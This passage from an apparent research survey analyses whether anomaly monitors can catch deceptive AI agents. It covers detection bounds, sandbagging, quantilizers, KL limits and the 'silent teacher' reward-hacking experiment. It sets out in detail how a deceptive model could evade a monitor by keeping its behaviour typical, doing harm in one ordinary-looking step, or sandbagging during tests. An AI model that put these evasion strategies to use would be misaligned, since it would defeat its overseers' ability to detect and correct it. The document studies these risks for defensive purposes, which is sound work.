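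Chen and colleagues were able to recover most of the detector's lost performance. The detector groups examples by the internal activity they produce in the model, and harmful examples mostly fell into different groups from unfamiliar harmless ones. The researchers adjusted the scores for each group using labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, after which the AUROC was above 0.96 for every model. This shows that the models' internal activity contained information about harm, but the researchers needed labelled examples of harm to use it, and a typicality-based monitor is supposed to work without them.

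### Misbehaviour by the model itself

A monitor for agents has to judge what the model does, but most of the texts in T3's tests were written by people. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) came closer to this task by testing monitors on conversations in which an AI assistant misbehaves. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then tested whether it caught those kinds, both alone and with scores from detectors of unusual text added to its own.

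One added detector used perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is on average. Another used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the guard model's internal activity is from the centre of the safe examples, allowing for how much those examples vary in each direction. The researchers set each threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations were above it. With Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, as the underlying model, the monitors flagged these shares of conversations:

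| Conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant tries to control the user | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 65% | 70% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| Scheming in the written reasoning | 37% | 48% | 51% |
| Harmful tool use hidden from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
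| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding both detectors raised the average across the seven kinds of misbehaviour from 39% to 46%. The gain came from failures that the guard model had not learned to recognise. It was largest on jailbreaks and on scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test and is planning for harmful ends. Because these plans are written out, the result applies to harm that a monitor can read.

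The results were much worse when the assistant misused a tool without telling the user, lied about whether a tool had worked, or wrote code with security flaws. None of the methods that Feng and colleagues tried reached 20% on these sets. This is partly because a lie about a tool may take up only a few words. Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, and Feng and colleagues found that the many ordinary words outweighed the few surprising ones. They also suggest that the guard model's internal activity blurs distinctions that training did not require, much as the image classifier's features blurred the difference between cats and dogs.

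The combined score gave unusualness only as much weight as it could without losing familiar kinds of harm, which limited what the added detectors could do. That weight was still enough for the monitor with Mahalanobis distance to flag 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations. At the same threshold, it flagged only 1.8% of conversations with insecure code, scoring a change of language as far more unusual than a security flaw. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's baseline cut the false alarms to 7.6% but did not solve the problem with insecure code.

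### Whether harm has to be unusual

Ganguly and colleagues write that adversarial prompts "must deviate from the statistical regularities" of typical language, because an attacker has to exploit weaknesses in what the model has learned. This is a stronger claim than that harm tends to stand out. Their most direct evidence is a test on 46 harmful requests that other researchers had disguised as innocent questions. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and, if the reported rate is a miss rate, missed only two of the requests.

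The result shows that a disguise can fail. But the other researchers had designed theirs to get answers from language models, and had not adapted it to T3. All 46 requests came from one method, which may have left common features in the wording, and the safe prompts for comparison came from a general collection. Harmless questions written in the same way would be needed to tell whether T3 had detected the harm or the wording. Even with that control, the test would cover only one disguise, so it could not establish that harm must be unusual under every disguise, including those chosen after studying the detector.

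The argument about weaknesses also applies mainly to outside attackers, who need a prompt that makes the model do something it would normally refuse. Perhaps only strange prompts can do that. A deceptive model already controls the agent's actions and does not have to overcome its own refusals. Some harms, such as the weakened software test, may not require any unusual step.

Harmful and harmless actions must differ in some way, or they would have the same effects. A defender of the premise could point out that a better description of behaviour would reveal the difference. As with the edited test, however, the difference shows only if the log records the right feature. A developer who knows enough about the harm to choose that feature can write a rule against it, and no longer needs the harmful behaviour to be rare.

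## Why a model that chooses typical behaviour can pass

A better detector or better features would have improved many of the results on harmful text. But no detector can separate harmful behaviour from normal behaviour beyond the extent to which the two differ in the monitor's records. This limit comes from hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics that deals with telling distributions apart. A deceptive model can choose its behaviour to make the difference in the records small.

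### A limit on every monitor

Let P be the distribution of normal sessions as they appear in the monitor's records, and Q the distribution of sessions in which a deceptive model does harm. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under P and Q. It ranges from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when no session could come from both.

Whatever its method, a monitor flags some set R of possible sessions and passes the rest. Its false-alarm rate is P(R), the probability that a normal session falls in R, and its miss rate is 1 − Q(R). Together they come to

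P(R) + 1 − Q(R) = 1 − [Q(R) − P(R)] ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

because Q(R) − P(R) cannot exceed the largest difference over all events. Three distances show what this means in practice:

| Distance | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates | Lowest possible miss rate with 1% false alarms | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 89% | 0.595 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 0.995 |

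The last column follows from the same inequality. At any threshold, the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the distance d, which limits the area under the curve to ½ + d − d²/2. At a distance of 0, the monitor can do no better than flagging sessions at random.

In the invented test on 100 harmful sessions, the lowest threshold gave error rates of 5% and 15%. These add up to 20%, so the distance between the harmful and harmless sessions in that test must have been at least 0.8. If a model reduced that distance to 0.1, the same monitor would do far worse at every threshold.

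*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, proves that one likelihood-ratio test reaches the limit exactly. The test flags a session whenever Q gives it at least as high a probability as P does, so a developer has to know Q to run it. A typicality-based monitor does not use Q, so it will usually fall short of the limit.

A more accurate baseline does not always improve detection. Zhang and colleagues treated one image model as the true source of normal data and trained a second model on 40,000 of its samples. They then used each model to detect photographs of celebrities. The second model described the normal data less accurately but detected the photographs better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the true source. Its errors happened to lower the likelihood of the photographs more than that of the normal images.

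The limit can also make detection look easier than it is. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) points out that a total variation bound restricts only the sum of the two error rates, not how the sum divides between them. Suppose the coding agent often has to choose among four edits to a test, one of which loosens the check. Honest work calls for each edit equally often, while a deceptive model loosens the check every time. The total variation distance is 0.75, so the error rates could add up to as little as 25%. A monitor could reach that figure by flagging every loosened check, but it would flag a quarter of all honest edits. To keep false alarms at 1%, it could flag only one loosened check in 25, and would miss 96% of the harmful ones.

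All these distances depend on the monitor's records. If the log records only that the agent edited a test, the four edits look the same and the distance falls to 0. Adding detail to the log can increase the distance but never reduce it. Recording more sessions can also increase it, since small differences may add up.

### What the typicality test cannot catch

Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge an exception of this kind in their test. They prove that the test is consistent, meaning that with enough data it will detect a batch from another source, unless that source's typical set lies inside the baseline's.

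The exception exists because the test looks only at average surprise. Over a long batch from a source Q, the average surprise under the baseline P settles at H(Q) + KL(Q, P). The first term is the entropy of Q. The second is the KL divergence of Q from P, which is the average evidence per observation that the behaviour came from Q and not from P. (*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* uses the same split to explain why foreign images sometimes get high likelihoods.) The test compares this total with the baseline's entropy, so Q passes in the long run if, within the test's margin,

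H(Q) + KL(Q, P) = H(P)

A source can therefore diverge from the baseline and still pass if its entropy is lower by the same amount. For example, suppose the baseline is the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a machine always prints the same sequence of 100 tosses with ten tails. The machine has an entropy of 0 and a KL divergence from the coin of 46.9 bits. Their sum is exactly the coin's entropy over 100 tosses, so the machine passes every time, although anyone who compared two printouts would notice the repetition.

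The deceptive model that always loosens the check would pass too. Each of the four edits has a surprise of 2 bits, so choosing the same one every time leaves the average surprise unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe the general case, in which the baseline gives several outcomes the same probability and a source can put their combined probability on one of them without changing the distribution of scores. In their example with a two-dimensional bell curve, a source moves every point onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The likelihoods stay the same, so a test based on likelihood does no better than chance, even though a person looking at a plot would see the line at once.

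In these examples the total variation distance is large, so a monitor that compared sessions or counted particular edits could catch what the typicality test misses. A model that reduced this distance would be hard for any monitor to catch.

The exception is more likely to apply when the baseline has high entropy. For behaviour made up of separate actions, entropy cannot be negative, so the KL divergence of a source that passes can be at most about H(P). A more varied baseline therefore allows larger differences. Its typical set is also larger, and as Nalisnick and colleagues note, a larger set is more likely to contain another source's typical set. A nightly job that always runs the same commands has only one typical sequence. An agent with four equally likely actions at each step has about 10¹² typical sequences of 20 steps, and an agent with 32 has about 10³⁰.

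The image experiments fit this pattern. The test often missed CIFAR-10 photographs when the baseline was ImageNet, which is more varied. When CIFAR-10 was the baseline, the test flagged 64% of batches of two ImageNet photographs and every batch of ten. The baseline for a coding agent that works on many projects in several languages is more like ImageNet.

The test can also struggle for reasons other than variety. When the baseline was CIFAR-10 and the foreign images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in 100 categories, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. But their exception requires the foreign source to lie inside the baseline, and here the baseline would lie inside the foreign source, so a simpler explanation is that the two collections get similar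 likelihoods.

### The argument in premises

These results support an argument that a deceptive model could get past a typicality-based monitor:

1. The model knows roughly what the monitor will treat as normal.
2. The model can behave that way.
3. It can do some harm by behaving that way.
4. Nothing else in the monitor's records separates the model's behaviour from honest work.

If all these premises are true, some harmful behaviour has a distance close to 0, and the monitor will flag it hardly more often than it flags honest work. The weakened software test is an example of ordinary behaviour doing harm, though how serious such harm could become is a separate question. The other premises are easier to dispute.

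Developers could try to keep the model from knowing what counts as normal by keeping the monitor's design secret. A model that doesn't know the threshold, or which features the log records, can't work out which actions would score just below the threshold, and the monitor may catch it if it guesses wrong. This hinders a model trying to do as much harm as the monitor allows. A more cautious model needs less information, because it can stay well away from the threshold by doing what it would do if it were honest, except where the harm requires something else. If the baseline consists of the model's own past work, the model already has a good guide to what is normal. Secrecy probably does more to limit how much harm a model attempts than to expose a model that attempts very little.

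A model may know what typical behaviour looks like and still be unable to produce it. People who try to make up a random series of coin tosses tend to switch between heads and tails too often, even when they know roughly what a random series looks like. A model that faked honest work for hundreds of steps might make a similar error by including too few detours or mistakes.

A model can carry out its assigned task honestly and depart from it only at the step that does the harm. The other steps look normal because they are normal, so the model has to find only one harmful action that takes a common form. Imitation is harder for a model whose plan needs many coordinated steps, since each of them has to look normal. Experiments are needed to show how well current models can carry out either kind of plan.

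The premise that nothing else differs looks the weakest, because developers can have the monitor record more information. Extra information helped greatly in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments. Their typicality test almost never flagged images of letters when it used the PixelCNN model of clothing. Of two other tests that also used the images' original features, one flagged every batch of ten letters and the other flagged 61% of them.

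The same two tests did worse on handwritten digits, however. They flagged 27% and 29% of batches of ten, while the typicality test flagged every batch. Some trade-off like this is expected, because Zhang and colleagues proved that no test of single observations can beat chance against every alternative.

Their proof guarantees that an undetectable alternative exists, but not that it is harmful or that a model could find it. Each feature that developers add to the monitor is another that the model must match, and eventually there may be no action that does the intended harm and matches them all. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on the monitor and the harm.

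### When misbehaving pays

A model that would usually pass the monitor still runs some risk. Suppose that successful misbehaviour gains it G, capture costs it L, and honest behaviour is worth 0. If s is the chance of capture, the expected value of misbehaving is

(1 − s)G − sL

This is positive only if s is below G/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 9, misbehaving has a positive expected value only when the chance of capture is below 10%.

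A monitor can therefore prevent harm without detecting any. If it would catch 15% of harmful sessions, a model with these stakes would do better to behave honestly, even though an 85% miss rate looks like a failure in a test. If the model believed the monitor was that good, there might never be a harmful session to catch.

The total variation limit shows when deterrence of this kind must fail. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of harmful sessions it can flag is at most 0.01 plus the total variation distance between harmful and ordinary sessions. With the same stakes, a distance below 0.09 makes a single harmful session worth the risk to the model, however good the monitor is, because the chance of capture is below 10%. The risk may also be worth taking at larger distances, because human reviewers may dismiss an alarm. If they dismiss half of the alarms about harmful sessions,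 the monitor has to flag 20% of those sessions to make the chance of capture 10%.

Deterrence also doesn't remove the model or change its aims. A deterred model would have the same clean record as an honest one, and might misbehave as soon as the risk of being caught fell. It might also switch from strange harmful actions to ordinary-looking ones, since the monitor deters only the actions the model predicts it will catch.

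### Good behaviour during a test

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models a similar choice that an agent faces many times in a row. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, in this case one for dangerous abilities. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. In this survival version, it must also keep its total score below a limit.

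The agent completes a series of test tasks, and each response gets a score for how dangerous it is. The agent has dangerous aims, so the score is also its reward. If the running total h reaches the limit, the developers shut the agent down or retrain it, and it loses the reward it has gained. If the total stays below the limit until the tests end, the agent can act without supervision for another T′ steps, and its favourite action gives an average reward of μ per step.

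Dyer and colleagues prove that, when the running total is close enough to the limit, the agent does best to choose the action most likely to get it through the test, provided that

h ≥ ε/β − T′μ

Here β is the smallest advantage in survival probability that this action has over any other, and ε is the most the agent could gain during the rest of the test by choosing differently. The condition is easier to read as β(h + T′μ) ≥ ε. The left side is the extra chance of survival multiplied by everything the agent would lose by failing. Good behaviour under test is rational when this product is at least as large as the gain the agent gives up.

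As with G/(G + L), an agent with more to lose has more reason to behave well. In this model, though, much of what it would lose may be the chance to misbehave later, so an agent that expects a long unsupervised period has a stronger incentive to behave well during the test.

The researchers simulated a test of 50 tasks, in which the agent's favourite action scored 78.4 on average and its safest action scored 2.4. With a limit of 1,000, the optimal agent took its favourite action for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then mixed in safer ones. With a limit of 200, it switched to the safest action sooner and chose it more consistently.

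Dyer and colleagues also propose a likelihood-ratio test to tell a sandbagging agent from an incapable one, which they model as always taking the safest action. The test compares how probable the observed scores are under the best sandbagging strategy and under honest incompetence. They tried it on 10,000 simulated runs for each kind of agent. With a limit of 500, it separated the two almost perfectly, even when the agent expected an enormously long period of freedom. With a limit of 100, which allows only one extremely dangerous answer, it was almost useless even when that period was fairly short.

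The difference comes from the total variation distance between the two agents' scores. Under a lenient limit, the sandbagging agent can take some dangerous actions that the incapable agent would not. Under a strict limit, it has to take the safest action nearly every time, so the two agents' scores are nearly the same and no test can do much to separate them. A strict limit improves the agent's behaviour during the test but removes the evidence of what it could do.

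Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent unaware of how strict the test is and how much freedom may follow, which gives some support for secrecy. But in their simulations, it helped that the agent believed the limit was lenient. An agent that didn't know the limit might assume the strictest one and act cautiously throughout. The test also relies on knowing the agent's exact strategy, and they concede that an advanced agent might foresee the test and sandbag in a way that avoids it.

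### Mistaken beliefs about capture

The agent in the survival-bandit model knows the rules and calculates correctly. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study agents that may be wrong about the chance of capture. Deception is worth V_S if it succeeds and V_F if it fails, while honesty is worth V_H. An agent will deceive if it believes that the chance of capture is below

(V_S − V_H)/(V_S − V_F)

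This equals G/(G + L) when honesty is worth 0. Each agent can hold only beliefs within a fixed range. If it tries deception, experience moves its belief to the value in that range closest to the true risk.

The agent's behaviour depends on where the range lies. If the whole range is below the threshold, the agent keeps deceiving however often it fails, and if the whole range is above, it stays honest even when deception carries no risk. If the range spans the threshold, the agent may stay honest for a long time, because it can learn about the real risk only by trying deception. But it may also start to deceive, since nothing in its experience rules out a low risk.

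Xu and colleagues tested this on language models from six families, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano. Honesty earned 10 points, successful deception earned 100 and capture lost 100, so the threshold was 45%. They used system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task, to induce different beliefs about the risk. Each model played 50 rounds and could see the last ten. They repeated this at true capture rates from 0% to 100%.

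Models whose prompts put the risk of capture at 10% or less deceived almost every time, even as the true capture rate approached 100%. Models whose prompts put it at 90% or more hardly ever deceived, even when the true rate was zero. When the prompt gave a range of 10% to 60%, models deceived less often as the true rate rose, but they often continued to deceive above the 45% threshold.

Since the beliefs came from instructions, the experiment may mostly show that models play the part a prompt gives them. It is weak evidence that training produces such fixed beliefs. But it does illustrate that how well a monitor deters misbehaviour can differ from how well it detects it. A weak monitor may deter a model that overestimates it. A model that underestimates a strong monitor may misbehave anyway, though it would be easier to catch.

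These results suggest opposite policies for developers. Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that cannot believe they are unlikely to be caught, which should make them behave better. In Dyer and colleagues' simulations, an agent that believes the rules are lenient behaves worse and is easier to detect. A developer might want an agent to believe it is likely to be caught during real work, but to believe the rules are lenient during tests. Either policy may be hard to maintain with a capable model, because a model that can work out what the monitor treats as normal may also be able to estimate how often the monitor catches anything.

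## How much harm fits inside typical behaviour

Even a model that always gets past the monitor can do only as much harm as typical behaviour allows. The most hopeful view is that typical behaviour allows very little. Suppose the baseline comes from a trusted policy, a source of behaviour (such as vetted employees) that developers rely on to avoid the harms in question. A model that acted exactly as those employees would in every situation would do no more harm than they do, whatever its aims.

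If the model's action probabilities equal the employees' after every possible history, and the world responds to an action in the same way whoever took it, then every harmful course of events is exactly as likely under the model as under the employees. This is because the probability of a course of events is the product of the probabilities of each action and each response from the world, given what has happened so far. The second condition can fail, for example if a manager questions an employee's odd request but approves the same request from an AI system. A company may also run a thousand copies of the model where it had one employee, which would multiply the total harm even if the rate per task stayed the same.

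Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, use this idea to argue that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that did both would be a very poor imitation. They also answer six counterarguments. One is that accurate prediction requires an inner process that decides where to direct attention, and that this process would seize control of the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that the choices of such a process would never have had visible effects outside the computation. Its simplest account of their consequences would leave out the outside world, so it would have no reason to try to control that world.

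The argument is strongest for extreme outcomes that no person has brought about. But people commit fraud, neglect their work and give self-serving advice, and a perfect imitation of an ordinary workforce would do these things as often as people do. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that developers train further to earn rewards.

### Matching the record

A monitor can compare only the features it records, in the situations that have come up so far, so it can't check whether a model's behaviour fully matches typical behaviour.

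Suppose a clerk handles 1,000 payment requests a month, approving the 990 genuine ones and stopping the 10 fraudulent ones. A model then takes over the job. It also approves 990 requests and stops 10, but the 10 it stops are genuine, and it approves all the fraudulent ones. If the log records only the decisions, no test on that log could tell the model's month from the clerk's. To match the clerk fully, the model would have to stop the same requests that the clerk would have stopped.

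Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about an agent that maximises a measure covering only some of the things people care about, in a world with limited resources. If the agent's efforts settle into a stable state, everything the measure leaves out ends up at its minimum. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a monitor, which restricts behaviour rather than supplying a goal. But pressure to match the recorded features doesn't protect the unrecorded ones, and it could make them worse if matching takes up time or money that would otherwise go to them.

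A model can also match the clerk on every feature, but only in situations that have come up before. It might treat every request as the clerk would have until something new happens, such as the company's first merger, and then start to behave differently. The log of earlier months would contain no sign of this.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

A deceptive model might take only actions that the trusted policy could also take, but choose the ones that serve its aims. Jessica Taylor's 2016 analysis of agents called quantilizers shows how much harm such choices can do. A quantilizer starts with a base policy, which is a distribution of actions, such as those people would take. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of what people would do.

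As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports, Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. To see why, write P(a) for the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops all but a fraction q of the base policy's probability and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1. It therefore takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does:

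Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

If each action has a cost c(a) that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c]/q

where E stands for the expected value under each policy. The proof doesn't depend on what the goal is, so the bound applies even to an agent whose goal is to do harm. Such an agent would reach the limit whenever harmful actions made up less than a fraction q of the base policy.

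Suppose vetted staff cause a certain harm once in a million tasks. With q = 0.01, the agent's chance of causing it is at most 1 in 10,000 per task. Over 10,000 tasks these limits add up to 100%, so the bound no longer rules anything out. If the agent reached the limit on every task independently, the chance of at least one such harm would be 63%, compared with about 1% for the staff. Treating all 10,000 tasks as one action and picking from the best 1% of whole series gives about the same bound, because the staff's 1% chance is again multiplied by 100.

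Harm that comes from a combination of actions can grow faster. An agent that picks from the best eighth of its options in each of two decisions can make a particular pair of actions 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely as the base policy would. If it picked from the best eighth of all pairs instead, the factor would be at most 8. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for which Taylor's guarantee is too weak. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that harms are independent, but a plan with many coordinated steps would violate that assumption.

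A typicality-based monitor can impose a similar limit. If it flags every action with a surprise above s bits, any action it passes has a probability of at least 2^(−s) under the trusted policy. Even a model that took such an action every time would take it at most 2^s times as often as the trusted policy. A threshold of 10 bits therefore limits harm to 1,024 times the trusted policy's rate, about the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

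However, this limit holds only if the recorded action determines the harm. In the clerk's log, an approval has a surprise of about 0.01 bits, so the model could make approvals only about 1% more common, yet in the example it approved ten frauds while the clerk approved none.

The base policy must also be trustworthy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably safe, but an agent that optimises as hard as possible might pick the rotten one. The paper also asks where trusted distributions would come from, and warns that picking from a smaller fraction may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails.

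A low average loss can also be misleading. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilizers lose their guarantee if the effects that the goal leaves out can include unlimited gains as well as unlimited losses. Large gains and losses may then cancel out in the base policy's average. Suppose half of a firm's honest investment tips gain $100 and half lose $100. The average result is zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would expect no loss. But an agent that could tell the tips apart and passed on only the bad ones would lose $100 each time. If we count only the losses, honest tips lose $50 on average, and the bound for q = 0.5 correctly allows a loss of up to $100 per tip.

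Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, agents were rewarded for leaning forward when the real aim was to hop forward. Agents that simply maximised the reward did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers did clearly better than plain imitation of people in only one task, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee for only one of the three tasks, and it was one of the two where imitation did better. Carey notes that the guarantee didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers learned from samples of human behaviour and could only approximate the best fraction of it.

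### KL divergence as a limit

Developers who train language models with rewards have often used a different limit, based on KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy β, it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/β(a)]

The sum is the average evidence for π over β from the actions that π takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is infinite if π ever takes an action that β never takes. Swapping π and β usually changes its value.

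The base policy is typically the model before reinforcement learning, and a penalty or a fixed limit on KL divergence keeps the new policy close to it during training. A monitor that collected evidence of an agent departing from its baseline would similarly push the agent to stay close to it.

But a KL limit controls an average, so it can allow a large increase in the probability of a rare harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from its base policy of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most 0.01%. Another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats could raise it to about 38%. An increase to 1%, which is 10,000 times the original probability, requires a divergence of only 0.08 nats.

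This is part of why a KL penalty may not protect against a badly flawed reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards that differ from what people want by a random error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while providing no more real benefit than the base model, even under a KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty can bring arbitrarily large real benefits. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

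Developers also no longer always use the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training that succeeded without it and argues that a KL limit reduces the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't correct the reward.

### When the baseline is a prediction

Another problem arises when the base policy only imitates the people developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an agent's behaviour can be close to such an imitation and still be very far from how those people behave.

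KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. For example, the trusted policy might be a coin that never lands heads. The imitation can't rule out heads and gives them a probability of 1 in 200, and the agent copies the imitation exactly. The trusted policy's divergence from the imitation is then only 0.005 nats and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite.

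The infinity overstates the danger here, because the agent's coin still lands heads only once in 200 tosses. But an agent that wanted heads and had a KL limit of 1 nat could raise the chance of heads to about 30%. Training on demonstrations does little to prevent this. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) explains that developers can use demonstrations to estimate the divergence of the expert from the learned policy, but can't compute the divergence in the other direction without access to the expert's policy.

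The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper is about new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that entertains every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Let E be an event that has never happened before. The theorem shows that once E happens, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the agent's whole future, is at most about

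K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

Here K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, U is the goal, and d is a small constant. The search for the policy needs the product of the target reward v and the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far, and the third term covers this number.

For each hypothesis about the people, the proof constructs a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the people will start to pursue the reward by any means. Each bit needed to write this extra instruction into the program halves the twin's initial weight. No observation before E can distinguish a hypothesis from its twin, so the twins keep their share of the weight however much data the imitator sees.

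Suppose the extra instruction takes 20 bits, though a real one would probably need far more. The twins then have about a millionth of the weight. If the agent starts to pursue the reward when E happens, the imitator will at first assign its actions a low probability. But each of these actions shifts the imitator's weight towards the twins, so the imitator soon assigns a higher probability to more of the same. The total evidence against the agent never exceeds 20 bits, even over a million steps. A typicality-based monitor with this imitator as its baseline could easily miss 20 extra bits amid the ordinary variation of a long session.

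More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find. A person's second month of life contains many simple new events, while the new events in a month of adult life are usually more complicated. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the unfamiliar road conditions that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering despite enormous datasets.

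The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists but doesn't show that training would find it, and the ideal imitator can't be computed exactly. The danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour. Still, any monitor that learns its baseline from examples has to give some probability to actions that the examples don't rule out.

KL divergence is nevertheless safer to limit than total variation distance, the measure that sets the bound on detection. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would let an agent do something 1% of the time that the base policy never does, while any finite KL limit would forbid it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

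### The silent teacher

To see whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent built on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. After each of the student's replies, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base policy for each whole conversation at either 10 or 20 nats.

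With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Shorter exchanges also let the agent fit in more of them and so collect more rewards. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model assigned a fairly high probability to continued silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence but couldn't sustain it as consistently.

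GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the unmodified model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budgets, the average divergence per token was lower, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. If a behaviour appears in one in 22,000 of the base policy's conversations, an agent that always adopts it has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base policy. They find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student's remarks in even one in 22,000 real conversations. Their estimate is informal, since nobody counted such conversations in Mixtral's training data.

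The experiment supports the idea that an agent can exploit simple patterns that a predictive model hasn't ruled out. It doesn't confirm the theory's claim that behaviour which nearly maximises reward is simple to describe, because the silence was simple for other reasons. A person would notice the silent teacher at once. But a monitor that used the base model as its baseline would rate the first silences as very unusual and the later ones as fairly normal, although the teaching was no better.

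### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the more cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to decide.

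Suppose two models of the payment clerk are still plausible. For a certain request, one assigns approval a 90% probability and the other 60%. The imitator approves the request 60% of the time, rejects it 10% of the time, and asks the clerk the remaining 30%. If either model assigned approval zero probability, the imitator would never approve the request by itself.

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent within a given KL limit of this imitator is therefore within the same limit of the demonstrator, which fixes the failure in the coin example. The imitator also asks for help less and less often. In a toy example, it imitated a travel agent who picked restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over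 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that if a bad event is unlikely enough under the demonstrator, it is unlikely under the imitator. But the bound on its probability under the imitator depends on the cube of a logarithm, so it may shrink only by a factor of a few when the event becomes a thousand times rarer under the demonstrator. The method also requires the true demonstrator to be among the imitator's candidate models. Nobody has a practical way to run the method on a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their proposal.

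*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can make mistakes it can never undo. The agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has met before, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both shrink towards zero, under standard assumptions plus the assumption that knowledge carries over between similar situations. An honest agent could therefore use atypicality as a sign that it needs advice. But the guarantee depends on the agent following the algorithm, and a deceptive model might not ask when asking would expose it.

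### Harms that need an unusual step

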